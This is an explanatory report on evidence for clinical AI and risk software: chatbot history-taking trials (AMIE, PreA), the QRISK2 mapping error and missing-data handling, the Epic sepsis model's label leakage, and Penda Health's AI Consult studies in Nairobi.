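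Finally, the study reviewed past visits and did not follow the patients afterwards, so it doesn't show whether those with lower-rated plans recovered more slowly. The researchers chose the five groups of complaints because earlier work had shown that the software was accurate on them. The result is good evidence that software can often propose a sound plan for a common complaint with clear guidelines, after a careful intake and with access to the record, but much weaker evidence that it makes better decisions than physicians in general.

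### A language model asks the questions

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is closer to a general assistant because it runs on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose language model, with instructions for taking a medical history but no extra medical training. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE had no access to their medical records, so it relied entirely on what they told it.

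The conversation had five phases. AMIE first asked for basic details and the main complaint. It then asked about symptoms and medical history, choosing questions based on the diagnoses it was considering and the information it still lacked. In the third phase, it tried to distinguish between the most likely explanations, summarized the information it had gathered and invited the patient to correct the summary. In the fourth, it presented possible diagnoses to discuss with a clinician, and in the fifth, it answered questions. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

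The summary for the patient is a simple safeguard against misunderstandings. It is less useful against omissions, because a patient who doesn't know that a fact matters may see nothing wrong with a summary that omits it.

Physicians who later reviewed 98 of the chats rated the history-taking highly. They found the family history inadequate in four cases, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one. In 43 cases, they judged it acceptable to leave out the family history. The chats also revealed that two patients wanted help with something other than the complaint on their chart. The study then excluded both patients because one's concern involved pregnancy and the other's involved mental health.

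A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. These supervisors had instructions to stop a chat if anyone was in immediate danger, the patient became very distressed by the AI, they saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. They never had to, but in three cases a supervisor spoke to the patient during or after the chat. One asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which describes the version that *The Lancet* published in October, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

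If a chatbot fails to ask someone at home about an emergency, nobody else is there to ask. None of the 100 conversations in the study was stopped, which is encouraging, but that is too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 3%. Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care before the study began, so the study didn't test AMIE in the cases where a missed fact would be most dangerous.

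AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. For about half the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Reviewers who did not know the source of each plan found AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good as the clinicians' overall, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, reading the record and seeing AMIE's transcript.

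Brodeur and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model assigned to its diagnoses during each conversation. Its confidence rose as the chat went on, whether or not it was right, and higher confidence was not associated with greater accuracy. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group. If a system is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, a rule that withholds advice at low confidence will withhold good and bad advice alike. The software at Cedars-Sinai Connect bases its rule on the probability of an emergency referral, which may be easier to estimate accurately, though Zeltzer's study did not test that.

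### Randomized trials of chat intake

The AMIE study had no comparison group, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 participants at two busy hospitals in western China. The chatbot, PreA, runs on a small OpenAI model and takes a patient's history before a specialist visit. Patients, clinicians and others who helped design it wanted it to be quick, so the developers aimed for eight to ten exchanges. Participants finished in about three and a half minutes.

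Specialists spent 3.14 minutes with the patient when they received PreA's report, compared with 4.41 minutes when they didn't. Patients also found communication easier. Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had staff help, which suggests that people can manage this kind of intake by themselves.

The trial compared PreA's reports with ones that gave specialists only the patient's age and sex, so it can't show whether a chatbot takes a better history than a nurse or a paper form. PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the benefits may not have come only from its questions. The main outcomes were consultation time, coordination and ease of communication, none of which would reveal a missed illness. To keep patients safe, the trial relied mainly on the specialist who saw each of them afterwards, and on telling them not to base treatment on PreA's advice.

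When the researchers compared a sample of PreA's histories with the specialists' notes, the two agreed in 65.8% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, the notes contained no history to compare, and the two rarely disagreed. But the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so the agreement does not independently confirm that the history was right.

An experiment during PreA's development shows one way a chatbot can learn to ask too few questions. The team fine-tuned a version of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese primary care. In tests with simulated patients, that version took worse histories. It left out questions that guidelines recommend, as the doctors in the recordings had.

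A trial in the Google Health app comes closest to isolating the effect of structure. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for a medical appointment to one of two kinds of chatbot, both running on the same Gemini model. One kind had only minimal instructions. The other followed set steps to gather context, explain what to expect, give health information, suggest topics to raise and write a summary. The analysis covered 866 conversations.

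Clinicians who reviewed a sample of finished conversations judged that the structured chatbot had gathered context comprehensively in 74.6% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the other chatbot. Both used the same model, so the gain came from the instructions. This supports the lesson of the Leeds antenatal trial, in which midwives with a structured questionnaire prompted more of the important actions. Yet gathering context was the structured chatbot's weakest step. Its designers wanted only enough context to prepare someone for a visit, so a system designed to take a full medical history might gather context comprehensively more often.

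Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' ratings and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A company that judged its intake by user satisfaction could therefore miss gaps that clinicians notice. The clinicians' ratings were also limited, because they reviewed only completed conversations and about 42% ended early. They had no information about the patients beyond the conversation, so they could notice that the chatbot never asked about past operations but couldn't tell whether the patient had had one.

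## The QRISK2 heart-risk calculator and its missing entries

Intake software can ask the patient for a missing fact, but many risk calculators get their data from the health record, and the clinician may look only at the resulting percentage. British general practices had used one such calculator, QRISK2, for about seven years before anyone found that data from some patient records was reaching it incorrectly.

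### What the score decides

QRISK2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke from their age, sex, ethnicity, smoking, blood pressure, weight for height, cholesterol, family history, neighbourhood deprivation, and illnesses such as diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis.

Each risk factor multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes among otherwise similar people by a number called a hazard ratio. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) gives a hazard ratio of 1.30 for rheumatoid arthritis in men. If a man's chance of going ten years without a heart attack or stroke is S, a factor with hazard ratio h changes that chance to S to the power h. Suppose a man's risk would be 8% without arthritis, which is a 0.92 chance of having neither. With arthritis, that chance falls to 0.92 to the power 1.30, or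 about 0.897, and his risk is 10.3%.

That difference could change his treatment. NICE, which writes treatment guidance for the National Health Service (NHS), recommends offering cholesterol-lowering statins to people whose risk is above 10% if lifestyle changes don't work or don't suit them. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%. In 2016 NICE still used 20% as the threshold for recommending drug treatment to people with mildly raised blood pressure.

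The 10% threshold came from economic modelling, according to *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators*, and nothing changes in the body when a person crosses it. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for someone at 3% or 30%, but it can determine whether someone at 9.5% gets a statin. NICE tells doctors to treat the score as an estimate and to use their own judgement.

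### Seven years of wrong scores

About 2,600 practices kept their records in SystmOne, a program from the company TPP. Another company, ClinRisk, had developed QRISK2, and TPP built it into SystmOne so that the calculator could fill in its form from the patient's record.

QRISK2 used one set of diagnosis codes and SystmOne another, so TPP had to match them. One risk factor can correspond to many codes. "Rheumatoid arthritis" in QRISK, for example, also covers Felty's syndrome and adult onset Still's disease. If the match for one of these were missing, the calculator would treat a patient with that diagnosis as free of rheumatoid arthritis. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes had been left out before it integrated the tool and that errors in matching the two sets had made the problem worse.

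TPP identified the errors in April 2016 and asked doctors to stop using the calculator. Scores as far back as 2009 might have been wrong. On May 12 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, confirmed that it was investigating, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016). The doctors' magazine Pulse reported that the first lists of patients to check went back only to October 2015, with older cases to follow. On June 9 the MHRA (2016) announced that the problem was fixed. By then TPP had disabled the tool and rewritten the code matches with help from the regulator and the NHS's information centre.

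NHS England explained the fault in a letter to practices, which appears in Pulse's *In full*. Scores could be wrong when the calculator filled in its form from the record, or when a practice searched its records for patients at high risk. The mapping error did not affect scores when clinicians cleared the form and typed in the facts themselves, or when they used the online version of QRISK2. The formula worked correctly but received the wrong facts. An assistant connected to health records could have the same kind of fault.

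A doctor who types each entry has to think about it, but has little reason to recheck a form that is already filled in. This doesn't show that typing is safer in general, since a busy doctor can mistype a number or forget a diagnosis that the record contains.

The errors would also have been hard to notice from patients' outcomes. Among people with a true risk of 10%, nine in ten will have no heart attack or stroke within ten years. A patient who scores 8% and then has a heart attack may have been unlucky. To detect the fault, someone had to compare the calculator's scores with scores from correctly entered data.

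### The patients to review

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, which comes from multiplying about 100 patients per practice by 2,600 practices. NHS England's clinical directors suggested this order for reviewing them:

| Priority | Treatment at the time | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or a condition that calls for a statin whatever the score |
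| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

An estimated 270,000 records needed checking, but probably far fewer people got the wrong treatment. The new scores used current data, so some patients had crossed a threshold because they had aged or developed a new illness. TPP expected only a "handful" to need another appointment because the error had pushed them across a treatment threshold. The MHRA called the overall risk to patients low.

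A low average risk can still mean serious harm to a few people. Grant Ingrams, a doctor on the general practitioners' IT committee, told Pulse that a patient whose risk was underestimated might have had a stroke, and one whose risk was overestimated might have had side effects from a statin they didn't need.

The third group was the hardest to correct. Statins lower cholesterol, and years of treatment had changed the measurements doctors needed to work out the right score. A new score below 10% might mean that the original score had been too high, or that the statin was working. NHS England suggested that doctors tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. The patients could then stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a yearly check of their risk.

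### Three ways to handle an empty field

The mapping errors could make a recorded illness look absent, but often nobody has recorded the information at all. Among the 7.9 million patients whose records Hippisley-Cox and colleagues used to build the newer QRISK3, only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had complete records of blood pressure, body mass index, cholesterol ratio and smoking status.

A calculator can withhold a score until the form is complete. This avoids false precision, and it works well if someone can still get the missing fact. But *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that calculated a patient's risk of nausea after surgery while the patient was already under anaesthetic. The doctor could no longer ask the patient anything, so withholding the score would have left the doctor with no estimate when they had to decide.

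According to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019), QRISK replaces missing measurements with the average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. The public QRISK website lets users leave their cholesterol and blood pressure blank if they don't know them. QRISK treats an illness as absent if the record has no code for it.

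A default can be right for most patients and still be wrong for the same people every time. QRISK puts patients of unknown ethnicity in the same category as white patients, and about 40% of the men in the QRISK3 data had no recorded ethnicity. The hazard ratio for Pakistani men compared with that category is 1.62, so a Pakistani man who scores 8% with the field empty would score about 12.6% with it filled in, if everything else stayed the same. For Black Caribbean men the ratio is 0.70, so a score of 11% would fall to about 7.8%. With the field empty, the Pakistani man might miss out on a statin and the Black Caribbean man might be offered one unnecessarily.

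The third option is to impute the value from known facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average systolic blood pressure is 130, the average body mass index is 26, and blood pressure tends to be one point higher for each extra point of body mass index. For a man with an index of 36 and no blood pressure on file, the estimate would be 130 + 1 × (36 − 26) = 140, which is a better guess than the average of 130. Practical methods use all the known facts at once.

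### How much better imputation is

Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice*, compared filling in missing values with averages and with personalised imputation, using data from two groups of heart patients and people at risk. Personalised imputation reduced the error in the score, measured before its conversion to a percentage, from 0.13 to 0.10 and raised discrimination from 0.68 to 0.70. Discrimination is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has a heart attack or stroke sooner also has the higher score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

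The error fell by nearly a quarter and the predicted risks matched actual outcomes more closely, but the ranking of patients improved only slightly. The match between predicted risks and outcomes got worse when the researchers based the imputation on a different group of patients, so a hospital can't safely use another's imputation model without checking it.

Simple defaults may work as well as more complex methods in some settings. Berkelmans and colleagues tested ways of filling in missing values on Swedish and Scottish diabetes registers, and found that using the median, the middle value, ranked patients about as well as more complex methods. The methods differed only when the most important fact, such as age, was missing.

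A default can hurt an individual while barely changing results like these, which describe whole groups. Pate and colleagues applied one risk model to the same records twice, first filling gaps with averages and then with plausible individual values. Among men whose risk a model like QRISK2 had put at 9% to 10%, 95% had new scores between 5.1% and 13.7% with averages, and between 4.6% and 15.8% with individual values. Most of the spread came from other modelling choices, especially whether the model allowed for the long decline in heart disease. They still called the uncertainty from averages avoidable, because a clinician can usually take the missing measurement.

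A missing entry can be informative. Doctors order a blood test more often when they suspect a problem, so a patient without one may be healthier than average. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested ways of predicting bloodstream infections at a Belgian hospital, and giving the model a record of which values were missing generally worked better than the other approaches. But the method depends on doctors' habits staying the same. If the hospital began testing everyone, a missing result would no longer suggest better health. The method also seems less suited to a chat, where a user may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters.

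### Whether clinicians accept estimated values

Imputation can help only if clinicians will act on the result. Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024), in *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, gave 17 clinicians in Utrecht three heart-patient vignettes with missing facts. The clinicians guessed the missing values, then saw the software's estimates and finally the true values.

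They mostly found the estimates realistic but were not always comfortable using them. When only blood pressure and a blood marker of inflammation were missing, 67% were comfortable with the predicted risk, but this fell to 29% when the missing entries were the inflammation marker, the patient's cholesterol and the time since their first heart problem. Only 18%, 8% and 15% would have used the estimates to choose a treatment in the three cases. Most wanted to measure cholesterol anyway, though few cared about the inflammation marker.

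Clinicians' comfort was a poor guide to how well the imputation had worked. In the third vignette, blood pressure, diabetes and the use of a blood-thinning drug were missing. Fewer than one in five clinicians were comfortable with the result, but 92% judged the error in the predicted risk acceptable once they saw the true values. The software had given diabetes as a probability, which clinicians found awkward because a patient either has diabetes or doesn't. Showing the margin of error also tended to make them less comfortable, which may have been sensible, because the margins were very wide.

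Only 13 clinicians finished the study, and they were not treating real patients. But their preference for measuring makes sense, because they could phone the patient about diabetes or order a blood test. An estimate was most useful to them for deciding whether to do either.

### Matching development to use

A calculator can also go wrong when missing data is handled differently in use than it was in development. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues built QRISK3 with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results. In use, QRISK fills gaps with averages and treats unrecorded illnesses as absent.

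In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues tested whether such mismatches matter. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients to build a model and 100,000 to test it, then repeated the comparison on the records of 6,600 lung surgery patients. If a model will run only on complete data, they recommend multiple imputation for building and testing it. If it will run with gaps, they recommend filling them the same way during building, testing and clinical use.

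Suppose people with high blood pressure also tend to have high cholesterol. A model built for complete data gives blood pressure and cholesterol separate weights. If the cholesterol field is empty and the program fills in an average, a patient with high blood pressure gets too low a score, because their cholesterol is probably above average. A model built on data with the same averages filled in would give blood pressure more weight to make up for this.

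Developers often test a model with multiple imputation even though clinicians will replace missing entries with averages. The simulations showed that this mismatch also biases estimates of how accurate the model will be in use.

Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend, as one remedy, a separate model for each combination of available facts. If four measurements might be missing, this takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 models, which is manageable, but 20 would take more than a million. The simulations had only two facts, one of them sometimes missing, so they can't show exactly how much QRISK loses from its own mismatch. But Tsvetanova and colleagues say that QRISK would ideally have separate models for complete and incomplete data.

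### A man of 58

A calculator can also lack a field for a fact that matters. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) gives the example of a 58-year-old white man who has a severe mental illness and takes an atypical antipsychotic, one of the newer drugs for psychosis. QRISK2 has no field for either fact and gives him a score of 9.1%. QRISK3 counts both and gives him 10.4%, which takes him over the threshold for a statin.

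His doctor may know both facts, and they may be correctly coded in his record, but QRISK2 can't use them. NICE warned doctors that risk scores are too low for people with severe mental illness, so a careful doctor might have offered him a statin anyway. But the doctor would have to remember that warning when the score on the screen was below 10%.

The gap can be much larger. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues describe a 48-year-old man who smokes lightly, has migraines and takes corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs. His score rises from 6.4% to 11% when the calculator counts the migraines and the drug.

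In a test on 2.7 million patients, 17.2% had a risk score of 10% or more with QRISK2, and the same share did with QRISK3. The share barely changed because QRISK3 moved 11,554 people above that threshold and 10,948 below it. About 12.2% of the people it moved above the threshold developed heart disease or had a stroke within ten years, so QRISK2 had scored them too low.

Adding the fields does not guarantee that anyone will use them. Al-Shihabi and Berry (2025), in *Improving the Assessment and Management of Cardiovascular Risk in Adult Psychiatric Inpatients*, found that none of the 17 patients on a London psychiatric ward had a documented QRISK3 score when the project began.

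### The limited QRISK3 score

People in England aged 40 to 74 can have an NHS Health Check, which includes a heart-risk score. Some have it somewhere other than their general practice, and staff there may not have access to their records. QRISK3 needs seven facts that the check doesn't routinely collect: migraine, lupus (an autoimmune disease), severe mental illness, erectile dysfunction, corticosteroid use, atypical antipsychotic use, and how much the person's blood pressure varies.

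The guidance allows staff to run QRISK3 without these facts for now, and calls the result a "limited QRISK3 score". Staff should explain to the patient that the score, and the care based on it, might change once the information is in their general practice record. This avoids both refusing to calculate a score and presenting an incomplete one as complete.

A limited QRISK3 score can be less accurate than a QRISK2 score. For men, the hazard ratios are 1.13 for severe mental illness and 1.15 for atypical antipsychotics, or about 1.30 together. The 58-year-old's full QRISK3 score is 10.4%, so leaving those two fields empty would lower it to about 8%, compared with 9.1% from QRISK2. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, but a lower score is expected because of how the two calculators work. QRISK2 ignores mental illness, so its score reflects the average risk of similar men with and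 without one. QRISK3 treats the empty field as a "no", which puts him among the men without one. People with these conditions lose most from an incomplete score, so the guidance warns that limited scores could increase health inequalities.

The label "limited" has weaknesses too. It has no code in the health record, so staff have to know what it means and explain it. Patients also can't tell from the label which way the score is likely to move. All six missing illnesses and medicines raise the risk, so the full score will probably be higher for a patient with any of them. A man with a limited score of 8% who hears only that it "might change" has little reason to see his doctor about it.

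Staff could ask patients about most of these facts, since many patients know whether they have migraines or take steroids. The guidance instead tells local commissioners, who pay for the checks, to specify that providers don't need to collect this information. Commissioners who want full scores outside general practice have to arrange the training themselves.

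## A sepsis alarm in Michigan and a note checker in Nairobi

A heart-risk calculator gives its score when a clinician opens it. Other programs run in the background and interrupt when something looks wrong, so they need the relevant facts early enough for a warning to help. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used in hundreds of American hospitals, did poorly in an independent test in Michigan. AI Consult, a language model tool that checks clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reduced the errors that reviewing doctors found. However, a later randomized trial did not show that patients recovered better.

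### How the alarm scored patients

Sepsis plays a part in about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient is developing sepsis, as the researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, built the model from the pooled records of three health organizations. The model gives each fact in a patient's record a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score throughout the patient's stay, every 15 minutes by some accounts and every 20 according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested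 a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

### Eight patients to find one case

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the Michigan hospital. Its discrimination score was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

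The model sent alerts in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct. It caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed the rest, about 1,700 across the whole study. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 180 had an alert, and about 22 of those involved sepsis. Another 44 patients developed sepsis without an alert.

The model's alerts were right nearly twice as often as random alerts would have been, given that about 6.6% of stays involved sepsis. But even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, and such frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue.

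Singh, who took part in the study, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it, and could not learn from the cases they missed.

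### Doctors' suspicions in the record

Suppose a nurse notices at 2:00 that a patient seems confused. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 2:15 and antibiotics at 2:30. Both orders go into the record. The model treats antibiotics as a sign of risk, so the patient's score rises and an alert appears at 2:45. At 3:15 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. The alert counts as predicting sepsis half an hour early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the alert appeared.

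Researchers call this label leakage because the data used for a prediction already contain a hint of the answer. Doctors' testing habits gave a similar hint in the missing-data study at the Belgian hospital. Such hints can make a prediction more accurate without making it useful to the doctor who supplied them.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much the Epic model depended on this. In 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they looked for the first order that suggested a doctor was already concerned. The order could be for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, using less data each time.

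| Scores counted | Discrimination | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the first order suggesting concern | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model looks excellent in the first row, but most of that accuracy came too late to help. In the last row, it does no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that some of the data probably reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

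Leakage is only part of the explanation, because the record also contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when doctors first showed concern, compared with 79 when they met the definition. The researchers built a simple model that used only vital signs, nurses' scores, personal details and past visits, and its discrimination fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Sepsis is hard to predict early even without leakage, though the Epic model's discrimination fell further.

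The method may also have slightly understated how well both models performed. It used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. Half of the sepsis patients met the definition within five hours of admission, while the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score. That may help explain why the result fell slightly below 0.5. The poor result still matters because staff would have received those false alerts.

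### Epic's reply and other hospitals

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. This reply is reasonable up to a point, since the Michigan studies measured predictions, not patient outcomes, and even a late alert might help if it brought a second nurse to the bedside or sped up a forgotten order. But Kamran and colleagues cite another group that found sepsis patients did not receive antibiotics any faster.

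Results from one hospital may not hold at another. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, though those hospitals may also have less sepsis to detect.

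Epic has since revised its model, but there is little independent evidence on how well the new version works. Hospitals can train a model on their own patients to account for local differences, but this doesn't seem to remove the basic difficulty. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that a locally trained sepsis model gave some advance warning but was only moderately accurate. Its results depended heavily on the definition of sepsis, and its high false alarm rate could limit its use.

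### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and who treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure.

Penda had already tried two kinds of decision support, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The first used fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve care, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the rules didn't cover most of the situations a clinician meets. The second, an early version of AI Consult, gave advice when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

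The current version runs without a click whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends everything in the visit record so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with instructions that include local guidelines and worked examples. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in less than three seconds on average.

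Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan as it is.

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. AI Consult gave a red warning that the drug was unnecessary, and the clinician removed it from the prescription.

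Penda took several attempts to settle when the check should run. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also added the green tick later. Without it, clinicians waited because they couldn't tell from a blank screen whether the check had found nothing or hadn't finished.

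### When the notes lack a needed fact

QRISK2 treats an unrecorded illness as absent, but AI Consult can warn the clinician that something is missing. The severity of the warning depends on how much the fact matters for that patient. These are some of the examples that Penda put in the instructions:

| Patient | Missing from the notes | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 4 with a cough and difficulty breathing | Breathing rate | Red |
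| Boy of 4 with a high fever and severe headache | Checks for meningitis, such as a stiff neck | Red |
| Woman of 30 with moderate lower abdominal pain | Urinary symptoms and menstrual history | Yellow |
| Girl of 4 with mild abdominal pain | Upper-arm measurement, which can show malnutrition | Yellow |

Contradictions count as well. A note that says "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C should produce a red warning.

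In a real visit, the notes on a ten-month-old with loose stools didn't say how frequent or how large the stools were. AI Consult gave a yellow warning because both facts help show the risk of dehydration. The clinician then recorded that the stools were small and not watery, and came every four to six hours. The warning worked because the baby's mother was still in the room and the clinician knew what to ask.

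In early tests, Penda's tool gave red warnings for so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically. Korom and colleagues describe the requests for more history as not unreasonable, but Penda set a more lenient threshold for history while keeping red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. This reduced alert fatigue, but it also lets some relevant gaps pass. For example, the tool might pass a note about a feverish man that doesn't mention past operations, even if his spleen had been removed.

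Penda's safety reports show the same limit. Staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm during the first large study of AI Consult. In three, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the clinician never entered the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

### Fewer errors in the first large study

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. The 57 clinicians who had the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 who didn't handled 18,990. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given.

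A panel of 108 outside physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the records, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover visits from March 1 onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29 of every 100 visits with the tool and 35 without it, and treatment errors in about 49 and 57. Clinicians with the tool also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and examining the patient. They made 10% fewer errors in choosing tests, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics.

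The physicians could judge only what was in the record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who examined a child's neck but didn't record it would look careless, and a reminder to record it would make the care look better without changing it. This probably explains some of the improvement in history-taking. It is a less convincing explanation for the treatment results, because removing an unnecessary antibiotic from a prescription changes the care itself.

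When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped analyse the results, and nearly all the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for further care (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), apparently because some people felt well cared for when they left with a prescription.

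The extra checking took time. The median time with the clinician was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

### The effect of coaching

At first, clinicians often ignored the red warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was still red because the clinician had not fixed the problem. In the first weeks, that share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the warnings.

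Penda then began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the tool and discussed cases where a warning had improved care. Managers showed clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Penda also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

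The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% in the first month to 16% in the main period, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. Neither first-month reduction was statistically significant.

Coaching was probably responsible for much of this, but the study can't separate its effect from those of other changes. During the first month, Penda also fixed slow responses and made the red warnings appear more reliably. One infant with low oxygen died that month after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Clinicians also had more practice by March, and the wide margins of error for the two periods overlap.

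Clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings too. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among the others. Some may have become better at diagnosis and treatment, and some may have learned what to write to get a green tick. Coaching didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians who ignored the most warnings improved at first and then slipped back towards the end.

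### The randomized trial that followed

A more independent trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, but two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

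The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics; at one clinic, 329 patients saw officers with the tool and 24 saw officers without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

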